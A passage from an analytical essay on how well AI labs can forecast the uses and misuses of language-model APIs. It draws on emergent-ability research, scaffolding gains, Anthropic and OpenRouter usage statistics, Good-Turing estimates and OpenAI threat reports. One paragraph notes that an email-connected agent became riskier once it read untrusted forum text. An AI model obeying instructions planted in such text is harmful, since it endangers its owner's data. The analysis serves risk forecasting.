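Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual curve. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, the small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image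 networks by choosing a suitable threshold.

Later work only partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a second exam starts to improve only once the loss drops below a certain level, even under continuous measures. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different cause of jumps. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as a model's starting values. At many sizes the models split into two groups: one could add numbers longer than those in its training data, and the other mostly could not. The split remained under a continuous measure. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a lab that trains one model at each size may see a jump even though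 the probability of success changed gradually.

The researchers got a similar split on MMLU when they reset the last layer of a small Qwen model 80 times and trained it further. Doing this from scratch with large models would cost too much, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to the models that labs sell. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

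Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, the lab would still have this problem. A developer can't sell accounting software that gets only most of the digits in a total right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same objection, arguing that people often care about the all-or-nothing measure and that researchers may not know where to look for the smooth one until they have seen the jump.

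Continuous measures do not always make a score predictable either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, compared five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the probability a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, correlated strongly with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers considered only the options printed under each question, that figure fell to 40%, and it was lower still for plain accuracy. A model's score also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option, which a scaling law for the right answer leaves out. The Brier score, one of the continuous measures that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not solve this problem.

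The dispute matters less for an API than its prominence suggests, because it is mostly about models that nobody has trained yet. By the time a lab opens an API, the model exists and the lab can test its arithmetic directly. Sudden jumps would matter more when the lab later puts a larger model behind existing applications, since some of them may then do things they could not do before. Even a smooth curve helps only someone who has already thought of the task, so it does not solve the problem of open-ended inputs.

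### What developers add after training

Testing the finished model does not establish what it can do, because developers rarely use it on its own. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. To compare them, they took a model trained with compute C, looked up its score with a technique, and estimated the compute C′ that a model without the technique would have needed for the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance on a task as much as training with five times the compute.

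| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on a set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times as much per answer |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | About 10 times as much per answer |
| An agent that writes code, tests it and tries again | More than 10 on programming problems | About 80 times as much per answer |
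| A fine-tuned checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 200 times as much per answer, plus 0.05% of the training compute |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% of the training compute |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would. The researchers estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Few organisations could spend that much, but almost anyone with an API account can write a better prompt or a program that calls the model in a loop.

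Some scaffolds let a model do new kinds of work. One research group connected GPT-4 to web search, technical documentation and a robot that handles liquids. Given an instruction as short as "Synthesize ibuprofen", the system could look up how to do it, plan the experiment and write the code for the robot. A lab would not see this when testing its model in a chat window, where the model cannot control a robot.

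The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they do not have high confidence in any single estimate. One calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, which suggests that the formula breaks down for large improvements. Each gain usually applies to only one kind of task, while more training helps with nearly all tasks. Scaffolds also do not always work. In one evaluation, for example, agents could find a password in a file system but failed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

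The figures are also from 2023 and earlier. Labs have since built reasoning models, which *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as learning to carry out multi-step tasks through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). A developer who asks such a model to think step by step should gain less than in 2023, because the lab's training already provides most of that gain. It is less clear whether newer scaffolds make up for this. Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains change as models grow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that progress that looks continuous on benchmark averages might show larger jumps once better scaffolds are included.

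A lab's own engineers can build scaffolds before release and measure what they add, but only with techniques that exist by then. When the lab decides to adopt a new technique internally, it can run tests before and after. Once the API is open, outside developers adopt techniques without telling anyone, and some will use methods that nobody had invented when the lab did its testing, as happened with OpenClaw.

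### Users know what they need

An application also needs somebody who wants it, and that person usually does not work at the lab. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, described the general problem in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994). Information is sticky when it is hard to move to another place in a form that people there can use. Knowledge of a need tends to be sticky. The receptionist at the veterinary clinic knows that half the calls after Easter are about chocolate, and that one insurer rejects any claim without the dog's weight on it. She has never written this down and would not think to tell an AI company.

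Von Hippel had earlier studied 111 innovations in scientific instruments, such as electron microscopes, and found that users, not manufacturers, had invented, built and first tested about 80% of the important ones. In later work he described how a manufacturer can respond by giving customers a toolkit and letting them design the product themselves. An API is such a toolkit. The lab knows how to train models and the customer knows the clinic, and neither has to explain much to the other. As a result, the lab doesn't find out what customers need until they have built it, if it finds out at all.

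Some of this knowledge is much easier to pass on than the rest. Latitude told OpenAI about its text adventure before the API opened, and any lab can interview nurses or accountants. Developers often aren't the users either, so they also have to learn from others, as the small firm that wrote the vet clinic's program did. A lab could therefore discover many uses by asking, but it would have to ask in thousands of trades, and most of the answers would be of little use to it. This is presumably why labs talk to a few large customers and leave the rest to developers using the API.

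### Many builders who do not consult each other

Stickiness explains why one customer may know something that the lab does not. Having many customers makes the uses even harder to list in advance. OpenAI counted 4 million developers in 2025, so an idea that occurs to only one developer in 100,000 would still occur to about 40 of them.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described this pattern in *The Generative Internet* (2006), before companies sold access to language models. He credits the growth of the internet and the personal computer to outsiders, who could write programs and distribute them to tens of millions of machines. He calls this quality generativity and defines it as a technology's capacity to produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences" (quoted in David Post's commentary on the article). According to Zuckerman (2006), in *zittrain gets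 me thinking about generativity and aggregation*, a generative technology lets people do things they otherwise couldn't, serves many purposes, is easy to master and is open to a broad public.

A language-model API meets all four conditions, and it is probably easier to use than the personal computer was, since people can now do in plain English much of what once required programming. The comparison is weaker on control, because a lab can turn a developer away, whereas people could write software for a personal computer without asking its manufacturer. Zittrain worried that security threats would make consumers prefer stability to openness, and that regulators and companies would close the system down as a result.

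In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), the economist Kevin Boudreau studied 21 systems for handheld computers, the pocket organisers that came before smartphones, using data from 1990 to 2004. Giving outside hardware companies access to a system sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times. Some owners also gave up part of their control over the system itself, but the additional effect was about ten times smaller. If the same holds for AI, a lab can keep control of its model and still get most of the outside invention, including most of the uses it did not predict.

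Boudreau's second study, *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom?* (2012), covers software for the leading handheld platforms from 1999 to 2004. Developers join platforms that are already doing well, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. Boudreau therefore used changes in the labour market for programmers, which altered the number of developers for reasons unrelated to the platform's success. More developers led to a greater variety of programs, mainly because they had different specialities. But when a newcomer offered something similar, existing developers had less reason to invest in their own products, and on average this outweighed the benefits of a busier platform. Developers who joined later also produced less compelling software.

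The crowding suggests that much of what new developers build will resemble what others have already built, which would help a lab predict most of its traffic. But if new kinds of program come from differences among many developers, a lab cannot anticipate them by watching a few leading firms. These studies are about hardware makers and software businesses of twenty years ago, so they may not apply to people who make tools for their own use and have no competitors to discourage them.

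### Applications built from other applications

Developers can also use finished applications as parts of new ones, as the makers of Moltbook and MoltMatch did with OpenClaw. The techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review can also be combined. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. The model scored higher than it did with fine-tuning alone.

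The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as applications are added. The 300 applications that OpenAI counted in March 2021 could form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. These figures exaggerate the problem, because nearly all of the combinations would be pointless, such as a text adventure with nutrition labels. A lab could reasonably ignore combinations if each did only what its component applications do separately.

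Some risks arise from combining products, and one of those products may not exist yet when another is reviewed. OpenClaw's access to its owner's email became more dangerous once the agent also read text from Moltbook, a public forum. A reviewer who examined OpenClaw in December 2025 could have warned about untrusted text in general, but could not have examined Moltbook, which did not exist yet. Few such combinations have been well documented so far, so it is hard to tell how often they produce results that people would not have expected from the separate products.

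### Is a complete list impossible in principle?

Everything so far makes a list of uses difficult to write, but Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argues that it is impossible. His usual example is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. *Economics for a Creative World* (2015), which he wrote with Roger Koppl, Teppo Felin and Giuseppe Longo, applies the idea to the economy. The uses of a screwdriver are indefinite in number and have no natural order in which one follows another as 4 follows 3, so no procedure can list them all. Kauffman and his colleagues argue that without a complete list, nobody knows all the possible outcomes, so nobody can assign probabilities to them.

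In principle, a program could list every use of a text model that someone can describe in English. The model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible requests of exactly 1,000 tokens, and a program with unlimited time could print them in alphabetical order. It could list all possible strings of letters in the same way, and these would include a description of every such use. But the list would be useless, because it would also contain every description of something that doesn't work or that nobody wants, with no indication of which is which.

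Kauffman's claim is more plausible if a use includes the person's purpose as well as the input. Two people can ask for a translation of the same letter, one because his grandmother wrote it and the other because he is preparing a fraud. The purpose is not part of the request, and new purposes appear as the world changes. Nobody could have wanted to post on Moltbook before it existed. It therefore seems right to claim, more modestly, that nobody has a method for identifying in advance all the uses that people will care about. This leaves a lab with a launch date in about as bad a position as if the task were impossible.

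A forecaster can assign probabilities without listing every use. She can sort uses into broad kinds, such as programming, writing and customer service, and add a category for everything else so that all uses are covered. She can even estimate the chance of something new, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a random sample of n applications contains f kinds that occur exactly once, the chance that the next application belongs to a kind not yet in the sample is about f/n. With 1,000 applications and 30 kinds that occur once, the chance is about 3%. The method assumes that the next application comes from the same mix as the sample, but a new model or a popular new scaffold can change the mix quickly. The method also can't predict what the new kind will be.

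Forecasts can be quite specific once somebody names a use. Besides testing their models on the defendants, Ganguli and colleagues tested them on film recommendations, another job that people did not normally give to language models. They supplied a viewer's age, sex, occupation and past ratings, and had the model predict the viewer's rating of another film from 1 to 5. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, against 0.82 for the best specialised system. Extending the trend, they calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, and they concluded that companies were unlikely to use one this way for several years. The forecast applies only to a model that works alone from a prompt. A developer could offer film recommendations sooner by connecting the model to an ordinary recommendation system and having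 the model explain the results.

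## How much of the use can be predicted?

A lab can predict the general makeup of its API traffic fairly well. Most requests will concern software or routine office text, a few tasks will make up much of the total, and next quarter's mix will usually resemble this quarter's. Predicting which minor use will double by then is much harder, and nobody has a good way to predict an individual application. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which began publishing statistics on its API customers' requests in September 2025.

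### What Anthropic counted

For the first of these reports, part of a series called the Economic Index, Anthropic randomly sampled one million records from August 2025. The sample came from a pool of customers who accounted for about half the use of its API. Each record was one request and the model's response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude sorted the anonymised records, so the researchers could work with totals instead of reading customers' texts.

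Claude sorted the records in two ways. It matched each record to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of job tasks, such as modifying software to correct errors. It also grouped similar records without a fixed list of categories and named the groups afterwards.

Tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations made up 44% of the records, and office and administrative tasks about 10%. In the grouping without a fixed list, the 15 largest groups covered about half of the traffic. Most of these groups were about code, but customers also used Claude to write marketing material and journalism (4.7%) and to process business and recruitment data (1.9%). Teaching and coursework, which are popular in Claude's own chat product, were much rarer on the API.

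Anthropic also looked at how customers divided work between people and the model. Customers automated the work in 77% of the records, mostly by giving Claude a whole task, and worked with Claude or learned from it in 12%. Consumer conversations split almost evenly between the two. The difference isn't surprising, since a program can send requests when nobody is there to discuss the answers.

The sizes of the tasks also follow a regular pattern. Anthropic ranked the tasks from most to least common and fitted a line to those with at least 0.1% of the traffic:

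ln(rank) = 2.51 − 1.11 × ln(share in %).

According to this formula, the most common task should make up about 9.6% of the traffic, the tenth 1.2% and the hundredth 0.15%. The top ten should add up to 31%, and Anthropic counted 28%. The line for consumer conversations was nearly identical, although different people use that product for partly different things. A lab could therefore estimate how much of its traffic the fiftieth most common task will make up without knowing what the task will be.

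Anthropic's charts cover about 2,050 tasks, and the least common 80% of them accounted for only 10.5% of API traffic. Those roughly 1,600 tasks averaged about 64 records each in a sample of a million. A lab that planned only for the common tasks would miss most kinds of work, even though it would cover most requests.

### How much the mix changed

Anthropic repeated the exercise in November 2025 and February 2026, each time with a million API records from a single week.

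| Share of API records | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 44% | 46% | Higher again |
| Automated use | 77% | About 75% | Fell sharply |

A forecast in August that usage would stay the same would have missed the November share of computer tasks by two percentage points and that of the ten most common tasks by four. That is decent accuracy for a market in which the models kept changing. The most common task, correcting errors in software, accounted for one in ten records in November.

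However, small differences between these reports may not mean much. Anthropic (2026) classified the November records with a newer version of Claude than it had used in August, and different versions can sort the same text differently. The November report also puts computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of API traffic in one chapter and 52% in another, a gap three times as large as the change since August, perhaps because the two chapters treat unclassified records differently.

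Narrower uses changed faster. In the February data, Anthropic found two kinds of workflow whose shares had at least doubled since November. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was automated trading, including programs that monitor markets and propose investments. A forecast based on November's shares would have missed at least half of this traffic. Both are old ideas that need no new capability, so they would count as underrated uses if Anthropic had expected them to stay small.

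The fall in automated use is harder to interpret, because Anthropic describes it as sharp but says that collaborative use of the API rose only slightly. The automated share had looked stable at three-quarters for two reports in a row, so even a broad measure can change suddenly.

Anthropic also reported that almost all the work tasks in its February data had appeared in earlier samples. This is weaker evidence of predictability than it seems, because the tasks come from O*NET, which is a fixed list. If an agent writes a post for Moltbook, the classifier has to match the post to an existing task, perhaps a copywriter's, so a new application can look like an old task. The groups without a fixed list are better at catching new uses but harder to compare between reports.

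### Claude Code and the problem of counting requests

The share of the ten most common tasks was nearly flat between November and February, but this is harder to interpret because a large part of the API sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by February. Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits a programming job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. If a programmer asks it to fix one bug, it may search the files, read some of them, change the code, run the tests and write a summary, so one request may appear in the sample as several records under different labels.

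An invented example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose customers send 100 jobs, of which 40 are bug fixes, and each job produces one record, so bug fixing makes up 40% of the traffic. The customers then send the same jobs through an agent that makes ten calls per bug fix, spread evenly over five coding labels. There are now 460 records, and 400 of them concern code. The share of coding has risen from 40% to 87%, while the largest single coding label has fallen from 40% to 17%.

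So coding may have grown less in February than recorded, and the traffic may have become more concentrated than the 33% figure indicates. Claude Code is also Anthropic's own product, so these API figures no longer describe only what outside developers built.

### Days, deadlines and interviews

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the single week with continuous sampling, so it could track use by the hour. The share of personal use in its consumer products rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. API traffic followed a similar weekly pattern, with less personal use throughout. Among consumers, requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Their tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

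A lab can use a calendar to forecast this kind of variation. For example, it could expect a tax application to be busy in mid-April before any developer had built one. But the calendar would not help the lab predict whether people would use the application to fill in forms, dispute tax bills or claim deductions that do not exist.

The newest evidence is Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, for which the company's economists held 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that the economists collected close to 300 uses, and that interviewees described 100 internal tools in detail. Of these tools, 80 automated work that people had done by hand, and 20 replaced software that the interviewees' companies used to buy. One dental office had an AI agent answer late-night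 calls that previously went to voicemail.

The researchers chose a varied set of companies rather than a representative one, so the 80 and the 20 are not estimates for all businesses. Still, an observer could have listed many of these tasks in advance by watching what the staff did before they had the tools. That list would not have been enough to estimate demand, because the most valuable uses nearly always required the company to change its processes or jobs, and a lab cannot easily tell which companies will do that.

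### What the OpenRouter data add

All of these figures come from one lab. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from many labs, can see choices that no single lab sees. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses.

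In the OpenRouter study, programming was the largest use by the end of 2025, as in Anthropic's data, but its share had grown from about 11% of tokens at the start of the year to more than half. A January forecast that assumed the mix would stay the same would have underestimated programming's share by a factor of nearly five. The stable pattern in Anthropic's data covers a few months at a company whose customers already wrote a lot of code, and the OpenRouter study is a good reason not to extend it to the whole market or to several years.

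Part of the growth in programming's share reflects how the study measures use. OpenRouter counted tokens, while Anthropic counted requests. If a request with several files of code runs to 20,000 tokens and a line from a game player runs to 200, the first counts a hundred times as much in OpenRouter's data. The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 over the period studied, so programming could have gained share only because programmers sent more text per request.

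The second large use was role-play, which made up about 52% of the tokens sent to and from open-weight models. The model plays a character or tells a story with the user, much as in AI Dungeon. None of the 15 largest groups in Anthropic's August data resembles this use. Someone who saw only Anthropic's traffic would have greatly underestimated how common role-play was across the market, even though Latitude had shown OpenAI the demand for it in 2020.

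Both sources leave out much of the use. Anthropic's August sample excludes the customers who account for about half the use of its own API, as well as those who use Claude through a cloud company. OpenRouter's data exclude requests that developers send directly to a lab and models that people run on their own machines. Its customers are also more likely than most to compare and switch between models, since it sells that service. Neither source covers developers who connect to OpenAI directly. At the 6 billion tokens a minute that OpenAI reported in October 2025, its API would process 100 trillion tokens in less than twelve days.

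### Forecasts from 2023, tested against later use

Persistence is a simple forecast, and a lab can use it only once it has traffic to look at. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) attempted something more ambitious, which was to estimate from job descriptions alone which occupations language models could affect.

"GPTs are GPTs" rated the tasks in the O*NET occupational database by whether a language model could at least halve the time each takes without lowering the quality. Both human annotators and GPT-4 did the rating. In the version of the exposure score that later researchers mostly use, a task gets 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if somebody would first have to build software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks. The paper estimated that about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the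 tasks were exposed, and that about 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

Exposure means that a model could help, and the researchers did not predict when people would start using it. Comparing their scores with actual use is therefore a demanding test, but a relevant one for a lab trying to anticipate its customers.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant. It calculated a score for each occupation from the work activities in the conversations and from how often and how fully the assistant managed them. These scores had a correlation with the 2023 forecast of 0.73 across individual occupations and 0.91 across the US government's major occupational groups.

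Squaring these numbers shows that the forecast accounts for about 53% of the variation between occupations and 83% of the variation between groups. The forecasters did well at predicting whether office workers would use AI more than builders, but considerably less well at predicting differences between particular jobs. Some of the improvement for groups is automatic, because averaging partly cancels out errors about individual occupations.

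The comparison may also make the forecast look more accurate than it was. Both studies used a language model to make judgements about O*NET's job descriptions, so they may share some mistakes. And Copilot is a first-party chat product, so its use resembles only part of what developers do with an API.

Microsoft's score for each job measures actual use of AI for activities that occur in that job. Historians and passenger attendants ranked near the top, just behind interpreters and translators. But many people who ask a chatbot about history aren't historians, and passenger attendants also do physical work, such as carrying luggage, that a chatbot can't do. The score is therefore useful for predicting requests but is little help in identifying who will send them.

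### Where the forecasts missed

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) similarly compared the 2023 scores, which it called theoretical exposure, with observed exposure, which is based on the tasks people already do with Claude and gives more weight to automated use. About 97% of the observed use fell on tasks that the 2023 researchers had rated as at least partly feasible, so they were rarely wrong when they ruled a task out.

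The forecast was much less reliable about which of the feasible tasks people would actually give to a model. In computer and mathematical occupations, it marked 94% of tasks as feasible, but Anthropic found enough use to count only 33% as covered. AI companies have the most customers in this area, so the gap is unlikely to come from a lack of interest. The forecast also rated authorising prescription refills and passing the information to pharmacies as fully feasible. Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this at all, possibly because a doctor's office would need legal permission and a connection to the pharmacy's software as well as a capable model.

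The forecast was more accurate for customer service. Anthropic found that developers had automated a high share of what customer service representatives do, including helping with billing and payment problems. Companies that already answer customers by text have most of the necessary information in digital form.

This may explain much of the pattern. In Anthropic's August 2025 data, tasks with longer inputs also had longer outputs, but each 1% increase in input came with only a 0.38% increase in output. Anthropic gave the example of a sales strategy for an important client, which may depend on things the account manager knows but has never written down. A programmer's files, by contrast, are usually in one place. Forecasters could therefore improve on the 2023 scores by asking where the information for each task is kept.

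Price was less helpful for predicting use. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations cost customers over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common. When Anthropic compared otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with about 0.29% less use. At that rate, a 10% price cut would increase use by only about 3%. Anthropic calls this estimate preliminary, and it covers only tasks that customers already considered worth paying for, so it leaves out any use that nobody could afford.

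Another way to forecast use is to ask people how much of their work AI can do. In a survey linked to usage data from about 9,700 people, Anthropic found that users' estimates were higher than the observed measure but lower than the theoretical one. Across occupations, these estimates correlated positively with both measures. The respondents were heavy Claude users, so they may rate AI's abilities more highly than their colleagues do.

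A forecast based on occupations can be wrong even if every survey respondent is honest. Managers were 23% of the respondents in the same survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of the sessions, so managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things. A lab that correctly expected many managers to sign up, and prepared for requests about managing people, would still have misjudged what they would ask for.

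Researchers are a similar case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an analysis of 207,049 research sessions on Anthropic's consumer products. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude chat sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, although scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data higher in importance to their results. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. That figure predicted the share of chat sessions fairly well, but was a poor guide to Claude Code, which is built for that kind of work.

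### Estimating how much is still unseen

None of these methods can identify a use that nobody has thought of, but a lab can use the Good-Turing estimate, described earlier, to calculate how often to expect one.

Suppose a lab draws 10,000 requests at random, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 600 are each the only one of their kind in the sample. The lab can then expect about 600/10,000, or 6%, of new requests to belong to a kind that the sample does not contain.

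A request in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999 only if it is the only one of its kind. That is true of 600 of the 10,000 requests. The next request to arrive is in almost the same position as one left out of the sample, so its chance of being new is also about 6%.

Let pᵢ be the share of all traffic that belongs to kind i. The chance that kind i is missing from a sample of n requests and then turns up next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this over all kinds gives the chance that the next request is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing that by n gives nearly the same sum, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n. The lab can therefore estimate the chance that the next request is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds it has seen exactly once by n, without knowing the individual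 shares or how many kinds there are.

At six percent, an API that handles a million requests a day would receive about 60,000 requests of kinds missing from the sample. Most would be harmless variations, but the estimate does not measure how many would be harmful.

The result also depends on what the lab counts as a kind of use. With only three kinds, "code", "writing" and "everything else", no kind would occur only once, and the estimate would be zero. If the lab instead used kinds as specific as "fix the date format on a vet's invoice", nearly every request would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. Both estimates could be correct for the same traffic. Before quoting a figure like 6%, a lab should therefore define its kinds so that they separate uses it would treat differently, for example by applying different rules.

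Published statistics are little help to outsiders who want to make this estimate. In the consumer part of its September 2025 report, Anthropic filtered out groups of requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts to protect privacy. A rule like this removes the rare kinds of request that the estimate needs. Anthropic itself could count them before applying the filter.

Besides a stable mix of requests, the estimate needs a random sample and a classifier that puts the same request in the same category each time. Random classification errors can create false singletons, categories that wrongly appear to have only one request, and make the traffic look more novel than it is. A large customer can have the opposite effect. If one company starts a batch job that sends the same kind of request a million times, the rate of new kinds per request falls, even if developers are inventing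 as much as before. A lab that cares about new applications should sample applications, or at least developers, instead of requests.

The estimate assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, and a new model or tool breaks that assumption. Suppose a new agent appears the week after the lab draws its sample and soon sends a tenth of all requests, half of them of kinds the lab hasn't seen. The true rate of new kinds is then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 50%, or 10.4%, while the lab still expects 6%. OpenClaw spread about this abruptly. The lab can repeat the calculation every week, and a sudden rise would be a sign that developers have found a new use for the model, but the rise would appear only after that use had begun.

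## Which misuses and failures did the labs expect, and which ones came?

Labs have predicted harm about as well as they have predicted ordinary use. OpenAI named most of the broad kinds of misuse before they appeared, but misjudged how common some would be and what form they would take. It also prepared mainly for people who intended harm, but several well-known failures came from products whose makers meant none. Much of the detailed public evidence concerns OpenAI, so other labs may have done better or worse.

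### What OpenAI prepared for

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it had been studying misuse for at least two years, with particular attention to influence operations (organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception). *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in March 2022, compares what the company had expected with what it had seen. It explains that OpenAI first designed its guidelines and detection around risks that research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware (harmful software) from Codex.

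By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated some of these misuses, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be.

It did not sort its examples into those two groups, but the launch announcement of June 2020 shows where spam belongs. OpenAI had promised there to cut off spam, so spam is an underrated use in the terms introduced earlier. Racist role-play is less clear. The announcement mentioned harassment and radicalization, but someone who acts out a racist scene alone with a chatbot may not be harassing or recruiting anybody.

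OpenAI also admitted that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. Academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse that OpenAI saw, partly because they left out kinds of output that tended to accompany misuse, such as erotic text.

The only number in OpenAI's account is "hundreds", with no breakdown by purpose, so nobody outside the company can tell by how much spammers outnumbered propagandists. OpenAI said that year that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but the threat reports it began publishing in 2024 focus on case studies.

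### The limit on output length

In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, and OpenAI was concerned that propagandists could use a language model to write them much faster. It therefore limited the length of text GPT-3 could generate. It later ran a pilot study of long texts with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. By 2022 it had come to believe that short posts could be the greater risk, because they can spread misleading content or make it look popular.

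The result is plausible for spam and role-play, which don't need long outputs. It is weaker evidence about propaganda, because a lab's pilot customers are unlikely to include a state propaganda office. OpenAI also did not publish the number of customers or violations. The limit on output length would have inconvenienced honest developers building tools for drafting stories or reports.

Later cases support both worries. OpenAI's February 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users generated short English comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia, which appeared on social media and drew little engagement. They also generated long Spanish articles criticizing the United States, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published, at least one as sponsored content. OpenAI had not previously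 seen a Chinese operation place long articles in mainstream Latin American media.

Another operation tried to influence Ghana's presidential election. It mostly used OpenAI's models to write comments on its own posts, to make it seem to have an audience. This use fits OpenAI's revised 2022 prediction, while the Spanish articles are closer to its original fear.

### Which predicted misuses arrived

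OpenAI had prepared for two misuses, political manipulation and malware, and both occurred. Four of the eight case studies in the February 2025 report fit these categories, with three about influence operations and one about hackers. The other four are about a surveillance tool, fake job applicants and two kinds of online scam. These counts don't show how common each misuse is, because OpenAI chose which cases to write up.

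In 2022, OpenAI wrote about people generating malware with Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a slightly different case, in which Korean-language accounts sought ChatGPT's help with developing and debugging malware and with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets). ChatGPT assisted them with several parts of a larger operation. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described.

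OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a similar pattern among other offenders, who added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. A criminal network, apparently in Cambodia, used AI to make its scams more efficient and to reduce errors, for example. If this pattern is general, a lab could predict many misuses by asking a fraud investigator what criminals already do, since romance scams and false job applications are both much older than GPT-3.

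Such a list would be less useful for recognising misuse in incoming requests. In the employment scheme, which resembled known North Korean operations, people used OpenAI's models to write CVs, invent references and answer interview questions for applicants who did not exist. After apparently being hired, they used the models to write code, fix technical problems and message colleagues, as any remote programmer might. Much of the output would have been harmless if an honest user had requested it, and the requests did not have to reveal the fraud. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts connected to the scheme.

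### How much of the misuse ran through the API

Most of the offenders in these case studies used ChatGPT. OpenAI judged from the volume and variety of the surveillance group's prompts that people were typing them by hand. That makes sense for someone polishing a sales pitch, whereas the API is more useful for sending thousands of similar requests.

The surveillance tool apparently did not run on OpenAI's models. Its code most often specified a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI knew about the tool because its makers had asked ChatGPT to debug the code and write promotional material.

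These cases do not show that misuse of the API is rare. They were selected, so they cannot be used to estimate the API's share of all misuse, and OpenAI may find it easier to investigate users of a product it runs itself. Offenders also combine models from different labs, so one lab may see only a small part of an operation.

The API has carried some of the political use that OpenAI expected. In January 2024 the company banned a developer whose bot imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024), relaying a Washington Post report, describes the ban as OpenAI's first action over misuse of its tools in a political campaign. OpenAI's API rules already prohibited political campaigning. This case involved a chatbot version of one candidate, though, which is very different from a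 network of fake accounts.

### AkiraBot

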